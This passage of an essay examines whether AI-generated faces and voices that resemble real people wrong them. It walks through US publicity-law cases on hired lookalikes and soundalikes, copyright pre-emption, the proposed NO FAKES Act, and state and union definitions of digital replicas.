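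An ordinary man can also have a valid complaint about a generated face that resembles his. If someone puts his name under it, or sends it to his neighbours as a picture of him, people can connect it with him even if his features aren't distinctive. If a company trained its model on his photographs without permission, his complaint is as strong as a celebrity's. But he can't reasonably claim control over a type of face he shares with thousands of others.

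### What each side has to give up

| Case | Wrong because of what people believe? | Wrong because of lost control? | Wrong because of something taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor who sounds like a star | Only if the publisher lets people think the star took part | The actor has an equal claim | Only if the publisher wanted the star's fame |
| Random face that matches a stranger | Only if someone presents it as a real person in a way that puts the stranger at risk | No, unless resemblance alone counts | No |
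| Altered face that suggests a star | Only if it implies an endorsement | Yes on a broad view, subject to parody and comment | Possibly, if the designer used the star's photographs or traded on the star's fame |
| Person with common features | Only if a name or setting points to them | No workable claim from resemblance alone | Yes, if someone used their photographs without permission |

The audience-belief view gives the most sensible answers across these cases, but it implies that a careful disclaimer can excuse a company that deliberately imitates a star who turned it down, and that a private sexual lookalike wrongs nobody. Anyone who finds either result unacceptable needs a second principle. For the star's case, the best candidate is a principle against deliberately targeting a particular person.

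Defenders of control face a harder choice about what their right covers. A right against every resemblance would give stars power over other people's natural voices and give ordinary people vetoes that nobody could respect. If the right covers only the use of a person's own data, most of the people in this debate who say they recognise themselves in a lookalike have no claim. Those who base the complaint on training data avoid this choice, but they must accept that a voice can sound exactly like Calder's without wronging her.

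The sceptic is right about the bank's poster and the properly credited actor. But once the maker of a likeness learns that people are mistaking it for a particular person, the maker can no longer excuse the resemblance as chance. A company that then keeps quiet because the confusion helps sales has started to exploit that person's identity, even if it had never heard of them when it made the voice.

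## Likeness and imitation in United States publicity law

American courts were ruling on imitators long before AI could generate faces. In most of these cases, an advertiser failed to get a star and hired someone who looked or sounded similar. The main law that applies is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It is state law, so its scope varies by state. Plaintiffs often add a claim under federal trademark law, which forbids companies from falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product.

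### Where the right comes from

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had put on its posters without her consent. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the legislature passed a statute against such uses, which survives as Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. This history fits Rothman's account, in which the right began as a protection for ordinary people. The name came later, in 1953, when a federal appeals court deciding a dispute between two chewing gum companies over baseball cards held that a player could sell the exclusive right to use his picture, and called this a right of publicity.

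In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Judge Oetken (2025) writes that a New York plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent. New York has no common-law (judge-made) right of publicity, so somebody whose complaint doesn't fit the statute has no publicity claim there.

California recognizes both a statutory and a common-law claim. Section 3344 of its Civil Code lets people sue anyone who "knowingly" uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell something without their consent. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, Judge Goodwin (1992) quoted a state court's four elements for the common-law claim, which don't include knowledge: the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, appropriated the plaintiff's name or likeness for some advantage, had no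 consent, and caused an injury.

Indiana's publicity statute, one of the broadest, also covers distinctive appearance, gestures and mannerisms, but only for people whose identity has commercial value. An actress who complained, as Briony Monroe did, that a generated character had copied her mannerisms would have a stronger basis for a claim in Indiana than in New York.

### Lookalikes hired for advertisements

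In 1983 the fashion house Christian Dior ran an advertisement showing a wedding party. Some of the guests were celebrities, but one was Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis and worked through a lookalike agency. Onassis, who didn't lend her name to products, sued under the New York statute. Dior argued that the picture showed Reynolds, who had agreed to it.

In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Justice Greenfield ordered Dior to stop using the advertisement. He held that a "portrait or picture" of someone needn't be a photograph of that person, so long as it conveys the person's likeness and viewers will take it that way. Otherwise, an advertiser refused by a star could get the same effect by hiring a double. Reynolds could still use her looks at parties, on television and in plays, but not in advertisements that deceived people. The audience-belief view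 gives a similar answer for an actor who naturally resembles a star.

In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a video rental chain had hired Phil Boroff, a Woody Allen lookalike, for an advertisement. He posed at a shop counter with cassettes of two Allen films, under a slogan that promised to make customers feel like a star. The chain said the picture showed a devoted fan who had copied his idol's appearance. Judge Motley found this plausible enough that she wouldn't rule without a trial that the picture was a "portrait" of Allen. She instead ruled for Allen under Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, where the test is whether consumers are likely to be confused. Even people who realised that the man wasn't Allen might think that Allen had approved the advertisement.

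Her order let Boroff keep working as a lookalike if the context made it completely clear, for example through a bold disclaimer, that he was one and that Allen had no part in the project. A company could therefore deliberately hire a star's double and avoid this federal claim by adding a label, a result that critics of the audience-belief view find hard to accept.

### Singers told to sound like other singers

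In 1985, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials with popular songs of the seventies. It wanted the original singers but used soundalikes in ten cases. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, recounts that Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he heard it was for a commercial. The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Friends of Hedwig thought the singer in the commercial was Midler.

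The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but could find no law against it. The appeals court reversed. It agreed that Section 3344 did not help Midler, since the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" in the statute means a visual image. But it allowed her common-law claim, ruling that a seller may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan wrote that the court was not holding every imitation of a voice in an advertisement unlawful.

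In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, Judge John Noonan reasoned that the advertising agency would not have asked Midler to sing, and then told her former backup singer, Ula Hedwig, to imitate her, if Midler's voice had no value to it. He measured that value by what Midler would have charged. At trial, company officials conceded that they had told Hedwig to imitate Midler, and the jury awarded $400,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Ford was no longer a defendant by then, because the judge had found too little evidence against the carmaker and let only the claim against the agency continue (Los Angeles Times, *Bette Midler Loses Ford Sound-Alike Lawsuit*, 1989).

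Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, had a public policy of refusing commercials. In 1988 an agency working for the snack company Frito-Lay wrote a radio advertisement for Doritos modelled on one of his songs. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, Judge Boochever (1992) describes how the agency rejected a respected singer with a deep, bluesy voice and chose Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. An executive producer tried to make Carter tone down the imitation, then recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay knew the risk and chose Carter's version.

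The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the voice claim. More than half of the compensation, $200,000, was for distress. Another $100,000 was for the market value of his services, and $75,000 was for harm to his goodwill and future earnings from publicity. Jurors heard that he had spent days on the phone telling friends that he wasn't the singer, a denial that Jorja Smith also had to make.

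The appeal judges also approved the jury's definitions of "distinctive" and "widely known". A voice is distinctive if listeners can tell it from other singers' voices and it has qualities that identify it with one singer. It is widely known if many people across a fairly large area know it, so Waits didn't need to be as famous as Midler. The defendants' experts had testified that whether people identify a voice depends on what they expect to hear. Boochever replied that the law gave them no basis for separating distinctiveness from identifiability. The dispute over Sky supports the experts' view, since *Her* and Altman's post had led people to expect Johansson.

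Another jury instruction, important for generated voices, required the imitation to be good enough that people who knew Waits's voice believed he was singing. It was "not enough that they were reminded" of him. By this standard, Sky only reminded users of Johansson, because they knew it was software. The instruction is still right to focus on listeners who know the voice.

The jury instruction was meant to keep jurors from punishing an imitation of Waits's musical style, which anyone may copy. The distinction between voice and style would be awkward to apply to David Greene, because his timbre is plainly part of his voice, but a habit of saying "like" and "uhh" looks more like style.

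Waits also won on false endorsement. WIPO's *In the Courts* (2007) notes that the appeals court accepted the jury's view that listeners had actually confused the two singers. The court vacated the separate $100,000 award for that claim only because it duplicated his other awards.

### Evoking someone without a face or a voice

On 29 July 1992, a week before it published the *Waits* decision, the same appeals court decided a case about an advertisement that fooled nobody. Samsung had run a series of humorous advertisements set in the future to suggest that its products would last. One showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, over the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, who turned the letters on that show, had not agreed to it. The agency had chosen the robot's costume to resemble hers and called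 the picture the "Vanna White" ad.

Goodwin and the majority held that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under Section 3344, but left open when a caricature might become one. They let her common-law claim proceed because, in their view, it protects identity however an advertiser appropriates it. They reasoned that a list of nine forbidden methods would only challenge a clever advertiser to find a tenth. They relied partly on an earlier case in which a cigarette commercial showed a racing driver's distinctively marked car but not the driver's face. They also noted that many women have blonde hair and wear gowns, and some may turn letters on a board, but only White did so on the *Wheel of Fortune* set. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

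Judge Kozinski (1993) dissented, joined by two colleagues, when the full court declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* He argued that the game board made people think of White, because nobody would think of her without it, and a monkey in a wig would do just as well with it. He concluded that the court had given her a right over "what she does for a living". He thought the ruling made it unlawful for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity, with no exception for parody, and conflicted with free speech.

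He also objected that a state's publicity law can follow its residents, so a Wyoming advertiser who uses a Californian's likeness may have to answer to California law even if the advertisement never runs there. He gave the example of a character in a Florida commercial who reminds people in Reno of their local news anchor, who lives in California. The advertiser might have to pay for using the identity of someone it had never heard of. His example describes an accidental lookalike, thirty years before AI-generated ones became a concern. No court in these cases has awarded damages on such facts, and the majority had stressed that the Samsung advertisement was peculiar.

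The *Waits* instruction and the *White* majority seem to conflict on whether reminding people of someone is enough for liability. They can be reconciled, because the *Waits* jury had to decide only whether someone had taken a voice, while the Samsung advertisement combined several clues that pointed to one woman. On that reading, a voice like Sky's might be too weak to support a claim alone, but a lawyer could add the premise of *Her* and Altman's post and argue that OpenAI evoked Johansson just as Samsung evoked White. OpenAI's lawyer would answer that the post refers to the film, whose assistant is a fictional character.

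George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, the actors who played Norm and Cliff in the television comedy *Cheers*, made a similar claim about their characters. Host International ran airport bars that imitated the *Cheers* set, under a licence from Paramount, the studio that owned the show. Each had two robots sitting at the bar. Host named them Hank and Bob, but one was fat and the other was not, and customers could guess which characters they represented. A trial judge compared the robots' faces with the actors' and saw no resemblance.

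In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), the appeals court sent the case back for trial. It held that a likeness needn't be identical and that a jury should decide how much the robots resembled the two actors. The Section 3344 claim could also continue, unlike White's, because these robots had human faces. Wendt kept the right to his own face even though he had played Norm, so the licence for the character didn't decide the case. Kozinski again dissented when the court declined to rehear the case, and the parties settled.

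In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan sued over a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and promotional art showing a young blonde woman in a bikini taking a selfie. New York's highest court agreed that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" under Sections 50 and 51. But it found that this one was a satirical picture of a modern beachgoing young woman in general, and that no one could reasonably identify it as Lohan. The case ended without a trial.

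The ruling is a serious obstacle for anyone whose double has common features, because a court following *Lohan* could decide that the face doesn't depict a particular person. Nora Voss would have a better chance because her eyebrows are unusual.

### Cloned voices and the new actor who sounds the same

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are New York voice actors. Oetken had to assume at that stage that the facts in their complaint were true. According to the complaint, people working for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, hired them anonymously through the freelance site Fiverr. Lehrman got $1,200 and Sage $400, and both were assured that the recordings were for internal use. In 2023 they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast he had never worked on. Lovo was selling clones of the pair to subscribers under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

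These voices were replicas, but Oetken's July 2025 decision has consequences for lookalikes too. He dismissed the trademark claims because trademark law protects signs that identify a product's source, and the actors were selling their voices as the product. He compared the case to one over a baseball calendar, in which photographs of Babe Ruth showed the calendar's contents and didn't indicate who had made it.

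Oetken then imagined a new voice actor whose natural voice sounded very much like Lehrman's. The Lanham Act doesn't require knowledge or intent, so if a voice actor's ordinary voice counted as a trademark, Lehrman could sue the newcomer for speaking naturally. Oetken thought this would burden competition and free expression far too much. He distinguished the Woody Allen case, where the defendants were trading on Allen's identity, from a case where someone merely does the same job as a famous person and happens to look like them.

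The New York statutory claims survived. Lovo had argued that a later section of the law, on digital replicas of dead people, implied that living people had no protection against such replicas. Oetken replied that *Lohan* had already extended Sections 50 and 51 to computer-made pictures of living people, and that "voice" should be read at least as broadly as "picture". Inventing a name for the clone was no defence. The plaintiffs could easily allege recognition, since professionals had sworn that they recognised the voices and Lovo had boasted that its clones were practically indistinguishable from the originals.

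He said that the actors had plausibly alleged copying of their whole voices, as opposed to "certain attributes" such as tone or pitch. That distinction could decide a soundalike case, because a generated narrator with a radio host's low pitch and dry tone may share only attributes of the host's voice. He did not have to say how many shared attributes add up to a voice.

The actors' contract claim also survived, and so did a consumer-protection claim that Lovo had promised customers commercial rights it didn't have. The actors then amended their complaint about AI training, and in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss that part. Lovo filed for bankruptcy before he could hear the motion. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that he paused the case in May 2026 and that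 Lovo listed about $245,000 in assets. There has been no trial, and even a victory may be worth little to the actors.

### Why copyright permits a soundalike

Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. Under Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording controls copies of the actual recorded sounds, but not a new recording of other sounds, however closely they imitate the original. A cover band needs permission from whoever owns the song but none from the singer it mimics. Young & Rubicam had a licence for "Do You Want to Dance", so Midler had no copyright claim.

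Oetken applied the same rule to software. He dismissed the claim that Lovo's clones infringed the actors' recordings, because the clones spoke new words. He kept Sage's claim that Lovo had played part of her real recording to investors. He also dismissed the claim about training, because the complaint never explained what training was, but he let the actors try again. Copyright might therefore apply to what a company feeds into a generator, but it doesn't apply to a new voice that only sounds like somebody.

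Federal copyright law can also pre-empt, or override, a state publicity claim that essentially duplicates a copyright claim. The federal appeals court that covers California finds pre-emption only if the subject of the claim is the kind of thing copyright covers and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights.

Nancy Sinatra lost a case over alleged imitation in 1970. Goodyear had licensed "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" for its commercials and used singers who allegedly imitated her. She claimed that the song and its arrangement had come to be identified with her, but the judges thought that awarding damages would conflict with copyright law. More recent plaintiffs lost because they complained about uses of their actual performances, in one case a sample of a song and in another a film. An advertiser that licenses a star's real recording may therefore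 be safer from a publicity claim than one that imitates the star, which can seem backwards.

Google relied on pre-emption when it moved Greene's case to federal court. It argued that his complaint was essentially that Google had copied his broadcasts and used them to build a competing product. In July 2026 Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court. He wrote that Greene's claims concern the output of Google's system, a voice that sounds like Greene, and not its input.

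Breyer checked all four claims for copyright pre-emption. The two publicity claims rest on the use of Greene's voice, the unfair competition claim on Google's failure to disclose that it had engineered the host to imitate him, and the unjust enrichment claim on the commercial value of his voice and persona. Copyright can't cover any of these. A voice isn't fixed in any recording, so no recording can contain the whole of it. Greene might also have been able to sue for copyright infringement, but plaintiffs may choose which claims to bring. Breyer warned that any part of the unfair competition claim that rested on copying alone would be pre-empted.

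Google had argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the mimicry in that case. Breyer answered that the rule applies to imitation of a voice, whether by a person or a machine. He called Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor."

The order is narrower than that phrase suggests. A defendant who moves a case to federal court must prove that it belongs there, and the judge must resolve any doubt in favour of sending it back to state court. Breyer did not decide the second pre-emption question, or Google's argument that Greene had no valid claim anyway. A California judge later rejected a similar argument.

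Emphasising the output creates a problem for one of Greene's publicity claims, which is under Section 3344. Noonan held that the section didn't cover Midler because the voice was Hedwig's, and Google can make the same argument if its host is a clone of a hired actor. Greene may then have to show that his own recordings went into the voice, which Breyer treated as secondary. His common-law claim avoids this problem because a deliberate imitation by Google is enough.

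### A lookalike that nobody intended

Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented radio presenter, worked in California and had a large audience. Suppose also that listeners mistook the publisher's synthetic narrator for her, but the publisher had never heard of her. The table shows how she would fare under each kind of claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Role of intent or knowledge | Calder's prospects |
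|---|---|---|---|
| California common law, imitated voice | A distinctive, widely known voice, imitated to sell something | The imitation must be deliberate | She loses |
| California common law, identity | Use of her identity for advantage, without consent, causing injury | Not among the listed elements | Uncertain |
| California Section 3344 | Use of her own name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | The use must be knowing | She loses |
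| New York Sections 50 and 51 | A recognisable name, picture or voice, used in the state for advertising or trade without written consent | Not required, though a knowing use can bring extra damages | Uncertain, and she must persuade a court that the voice is hers |
| Lanham Act, false endorsement | A voice that works like a trademark, and likely confusion | Not required, but intent counts as evidence | Weak, unless the public treats her voice as a brand |

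Intent isn't a formal requirement everywhere. Kozinski's warning about the Reno news anchor depends on the lack of such a requirement, and a plaintiff could try to use that. But the broad identity claim has succeeded against defendants who knew whom they were evoking, and it is hard to see how a publisher has "used" the identity of somebody it has never heard of. A judge who shared Oetken's worry about the new voice actor would have good reason to reject Calder's claim on that ground.

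Similarity explains the outcomes less well than evidence of intent. Samsung's robot looked nothing like Vanna White, and Host's robots did not have the actors' faces, yet both cases went forward. The newcomer in Judge Oetken's hypothetical sounds almost the same as Lehrman but would not be liable to him under trademark law. Hedwig and Carter were both excellent mimics, but the evidence that hurt their employers was the refused offer, the instruction to copy a record and the safer version that Frito-Lay turned down. The $2 million in punitive damages also depended on what Frito-Lay and its agency knew.

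The plaintiff must still be recognisable in the lookalike. Lohan insisted that the game's makers had intended to depict her, but she lost because the judges didn't recognise her in the pictures. Commercial purpose matters too. Noonan said that the law protects informative or cultural uses, so a claim over a lookalike character in a film is much harder to win than one over the same face in an advertisement. When people can recognise the plaintiff and the defendant is selling something, the dispute is usually about why the defendant chose that face or voice.

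On that question, Sky differs from *Midler* because Young & Rubicam hired its soundalike after Bette Midler refused, whereas OpenAI says it had already cast Sky's voice when Altman approached Johansson. A casting note that mentioned *Her* would therefore be much more damaging to OpenAI than any similarity score.

Greene's case could depend on the same kind of document. If Google hired an actor for his pleasant voice and he happened to sound like Greene, the *Midler* claim fails even if every listener mistakes him for Greene. If somebody at Google asked for a voice like the former host of *Morning Edition*, Greene could win even if Google never used a recording of him.

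Calder's publisher didn't set out to copy anyone when it made the voice, so continuing to use it after the letters arrived probably doesn't turn an accidental resemblance into a deliberate imitation. But if the publisher starts advertising the narrator as a voice that listeners will remember from the radio, it is knowingly using Calder's identity to sell audiobooks.

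## How newer laws and contracts define a replica

American judges had no definition of an imitation to apply in the cases about hired doubles and singers, and the outcome often depended on why a company had chosen that face or voice. Legislators and unions have since written definitions with AI in mind, mostly of a "digital replica". Some depend on whether people can recognize whom a face or voice represents, and others on whether the maker used a particular person's name, pictures or recordings. A good lookalike is recognizable but usually made without those materials, so the wording of the definition can decide whether the person it resembles has a claim.

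### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let everyone, famous or not, decide who may publish a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 and released an amended text six days later.

Under the bill, a digital replica is a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" of someone in a recording or picture they took no part in, or in a materially altered version of one they did take part in. It must also be "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness" of that person. "Computer-generated" excludes human mimics, such as Ula Hedwig imitating Bette Midler, and "highly realistic" excludes Samsung's robot and the cartoon cat with a star's eyebrows. The "readily identifiable" requirement matters most for lookalikes because it depends on recognition. The definition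 doesn't mention the data used to create a face or voice, so it can cover a lookalike whose maker copied nobody.

As in the Tom Waits case, a voice must do more than remind people of someone to be identifiable as that person, so OpenAI could argue that Sky falls outside the definition.

The bill doesn't say who must be able to identify the person. The general public can't be the test for a private citizen, because most people don't know what she looks like. If recognition by her friends and neighbours is enough, one invented face could be a digital replica of many people. By the estimate used for the Minneapolis picture, viewers might mistake a typical invented face for any of 30 to 70 Americans.

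The version that senators introduced in May did not address this problem. The committee's text protects a publisher if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has not achieved public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. The committee probably thought the definition covered faces and voices that nobody had copied, because a copy can't resemble its original by pure coincidence and there would otherwise have been little reason to write the clause.

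A publisher must meet both halves of the clause, so coincidence alone is no defence against a well-known star whose voice is worth money. The bill would probably give no remedy to Steven Grove, the gun shop owner whose case is the best-documented example of harm from a lookalike. Grok's picture apparently resembled him by chance, and his face had no obvious commercial value.

The clause also protects coincidental resemblance in sexual images, although the bill withdraws its exclusions for news and satire when a replica is sexually explicit. A woman without a public profile would have no claim under the bill over an explicit picture that resembled her by accident. She would have a much better claim if somebody had described her to the generator, because the resemblance would then be deliberate.

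Under this bill, the origin of a resemblance matters mainly for people who aren't famous, and for them the word "purely" could matter a great deal. The dentist in Leeds has no public profile, but the publisher's generator learned from the dentist's podcast, so it would be hard to call the narrator's resemblance purely coincidental. The dentist could therefore have a claim where an equally obscure person outside the training data would not.

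The bill doesn't specify who must prove coincidence. It groups the clause with legal defences, which suggests that the defendant would have to. That would help someone like Briony Monroe, since the maker usually has the prompts and reference pictures. A studio that had used another company's generator might not be able to prove coincidence even if it had never heard of her.

### What the publisher has to know

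Someone who accidentally makes a double of a star wouldn't owe money straight away. A studio, publisher or individual is liable only if it knows that the material is an unauthorised replica or wilfully avoids finding out. Even then, it can escape liability by removing the material as soon as feasible. A website that hosts other people's uploads can be liable only after it has received a formal notice.

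Ruth Calder, the radio presenter with an accidental soundalike, would lose under California's *Midler* rule. Under the NO FAKES Act she could win if her voice has commercial value, because coincidence would not be a defence and the publisher would have learned of the resemblance from listeners' letters. A company that isn't an online service owes at least $25,000 for each work containing the replica, so 40 audiobooks would cost the publisher at least $1 million. The publisher could avoid paying this by promptly replacing the narrator.

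The publisher might answer that it had read the letters and honestly disagreed. The bill doesn't explain how much evidence a company needs before it "knows" that a voice is identifiable as somebody's. The experiments with mixed voices showed that recognition is a matter of degree, so a company can see a percentage without knowing whether it is high enough to make the voice identifiable. If sincere disagreement were enough to avoid liability, the bill would cover few accidental soundalikes, but if one letter were enough to establish knowledge, a company would have to withdraw a voice whenever anyone complained.

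A defendant can't use a statement that any resemblance to real people is accidental, like the one at the end of many films, as evidence of coincidence. Disclosing that AI made the voice is not a defence either. These rules are stricter than the order in Woody Allen's case and the audience-belief view, both of which let a clear disclaimer excuse a deliberate imitation.

The bill deals badly with actors who naturally sound like a star. These actors can speak freely, because a live voice isn't computer-generated. But if an actor licenses a clone of that voice and listeners readily identify it as the star's, the clone may be a digital replica of two people, only one of whom has given permission. The coincidence clause doesn't protect the actor, since the star is famous. A judge could avoid this result by holding that the clone embodies the actor's voice and merely resembles the star's, but the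 coincidence clause treats a similar voice as a possible replica. Judge Oetken refused to let trademark law silence a newcomer in this way, and the bill needs a similar limit.

"I Run" would be an easier case if it happened after the bill became law. The vocal was computer-generated and realistic, and the producers knew it resembled Jorja Smith's voice. Their claim that they never prompted for her would no longer matter much, because Smith has both public recognition and a commercially valuable voice. Her label might be able to sue in its own name, since the bill lets companies sue if they have an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. The producers would still argue that listeners needed the #JorjaSmith tag to identify her.

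### The free-speech objections

Some senators had doubts about the bill despite the unanimous committee vote. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the burden on platforms. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, reports that senators with such concerns agreed to work with the sponsors before the full Senate took up the bill.

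On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico, he asked whether the bill might cover the AI pictures that President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion.

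Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons, a Democrat, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", pointing to its hearings and committee work. Coons's reply is about procedure and doesn't address the objection. Blackburn's argument holds for scams, but the bill also forbids replicas that deceive nobody, because clearly labelling a replica is not a defence.

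The sponsors have a better answer in the bill's exclusions, which cover replicas in real news reports, documentaries and biographies, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and uses that are "fleeting or negligible". An Onion video that mocked a senator should be safe, although a court would still have to decide whether the satire was "bona fide".

The takedown procedure makes the objection stronger. A complainant can sign a notice electronically, and a platform that wants to keep its legal protection must then remove the material as soon as feasible. To contest the notice, the person who posted the material needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary. The platform then waits at least 14 days before restoring the material, and a joke about current news can lose its relevance in that time. A penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice should deter malicious complaints,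 but it doesn't cover a person who sincerely sees their own face in an invented character.

Lookalikes also fit the exclusions poorly. The exclusion for documentaries and biographies covers a replica that represents a person "as the individual". It could therefore protect a film-maker who shows a star in a clearly labelled biographical drama with some invented scenes, but not one whose fictional character happens to have the star's face. Similarly, an advertiser might have to withdraw Judge Kozinski's example of a character who reminds people in Reno of their local news anchor after a complaint, if the character were computer-generated and realistic and the anchor's face had commercial value.

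The Entertainment Software Association, the American trade body for the video game industry, made this argument about games in a letter to the committee's leaders. It warned of lawsuits by people who resemble one of a game's thousands of background characters "even by coincidence", and predicted that studios would usually win, but at ruinous expense. The letter is quoted in an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz on Mondaq.

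If 30 to 70 Americans look like a given character, and each could claim $25,000, a studio could face claims of $750,000 to $1.75 million over a single face. The coincidence clause rules out nearly all of these claims, because very few of those people would be famous. A studio would still have to show that the resemblance was accidental, so it would benefit from keeping records of how it made each face.

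The association also complained that the bill didn't properly separate tools built for harmful replicas from general tools that people can misuse. The bill does limit toolmakers' liability to products designed, used or marketed mainly to copy "specifically identified" people without permission. This would exclude a general image generator that occasionally produces a lookalike. Responsibility would then fall on whoever published the picture, who may know less than the developer about where the face came from.

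### Tennessee and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, covers a voice that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Its test is close to that of the federal bill, but the word "simulation" suggests that someone is being imitated, so a judge could more easily exclude a chance resemblance. Anyone who publishes such a voice is also liable only if they know that the person hasn't authorised it. Donaldson notes that the federal bill would leave Tennessee's law in place, since it preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025.

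New York has used stricter tests of likeness. Its law on contracts for digital replicas, in force since January 2025, defines a replica as a simulation so close that a layperson couldn't readily distinguish it from the person's authentic voice or likeness. The result depends heavily on who makes the comparison, since strangers often fail to match even two real recordings of one speaker. The law regulates what performers can sign away, so it gives a performer who has signed nothing no claim against a soundalike.

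An earlier New York statute on dead performers originally required a performance so realistic that a reasonable observer would attribute it to the person portrayed "and no other individual". Read literally, those words would exclude a voice that reminds half its listeners of one person and half of another. The NotebookLM host might fail such a test simply because people heard several different presenters in it.

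New York also regulates advertising that uses invented people. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" any "synthetic performer" they knowingly use. *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (Neumann, 2026) describes it as the first such state law, in force since 9 June 2026. An advertiser pays $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

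A synthetic performer is a digital asset "intended to create the impression" of a performance by a human who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". It is unclear whether the advertiser must merely intend the face to be unrecognisable or whether the face must actually be so. Suppose an advertiser invents a face and viewers recognise a famous actress in it. If only the advertiser's intention matters, the advertiser must disclose that the face is synthetic. If the face must actually be unrecognisable, the disclosure rule does not cover it, and the advertisement most likely to mislead people about the actress needs no label. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) paraphrases the definition as covering a performer "who nonetheless is not recognizable", which sounds more like the second reading. But the statute's wording is at least as easy to read as a test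 of intention, which avoids the odd outcome.

The law leaves Sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law unchanged, so the actress keeps her other claims either way. It doesn't cover a voice like Sky's, because its definition includes only visual performances and it exempts audio advertisements. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work, so a trailer for *Misaligned* featuring Tilly Norwood would probably not need a label.

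### Film and television contracts

Hollywood's contracts go into more detail about faces than most statutes do. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiates them with the studios, and they bind only the producers who sign. According to a union summary of the 2023 agreement, performers have a right of consent when a producer prompts a generator with their name and features and the resulting character has a recognisable "principal facial feature" (eyes, ears, nose or mouth).

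This rule combines both kinds of test. The producer must have used the name in a prompt, and somebody must be able to recognise the feature. The rule would not cover a producer who described an actress without naming her, even if the description produced a recognisable face, or a producer whose generator reproduced her unprompted.

The list of features is also an odd guide to what makes a face recognisable. It omits hair length, face proportions and forehead height, which mattered most to own-group viewers in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Nora Voss could object to a character with her widely spaced eyes, but she might have no right of consent over one with only her thick eyebrows. Yet the rule protects a performer from a character who shares just her mouth, which may not be enough for anyone to recognise the face as hers.

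The union's own explanations differ by a few words. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) treats a character as a digital replica if it is "created to resemble an actual performer". Another SAG-AFTRA bulletin, on the basics of AI, drops "created to" and counts any character that "resembles an actual performer". Only the second wording covers a character that resembles a performer by chance, which shows how easily a test of intention can turn into a test of the result. Both bulletins are guidance for members, so an arbitrator would go by the contract.

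SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a successor agreement in 2026, with 91.4% in favour according to Screen Daily. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the agreement's rules on "Synthetics", the new name for synthetic performers. A Synthetic is an AI-generated asset in a role for which the producer has hired no natural performer. It is intended to give, and does give, the clear impression of a natural performer, but it is not recognisable as an identifiable one, and no natural person voices it.

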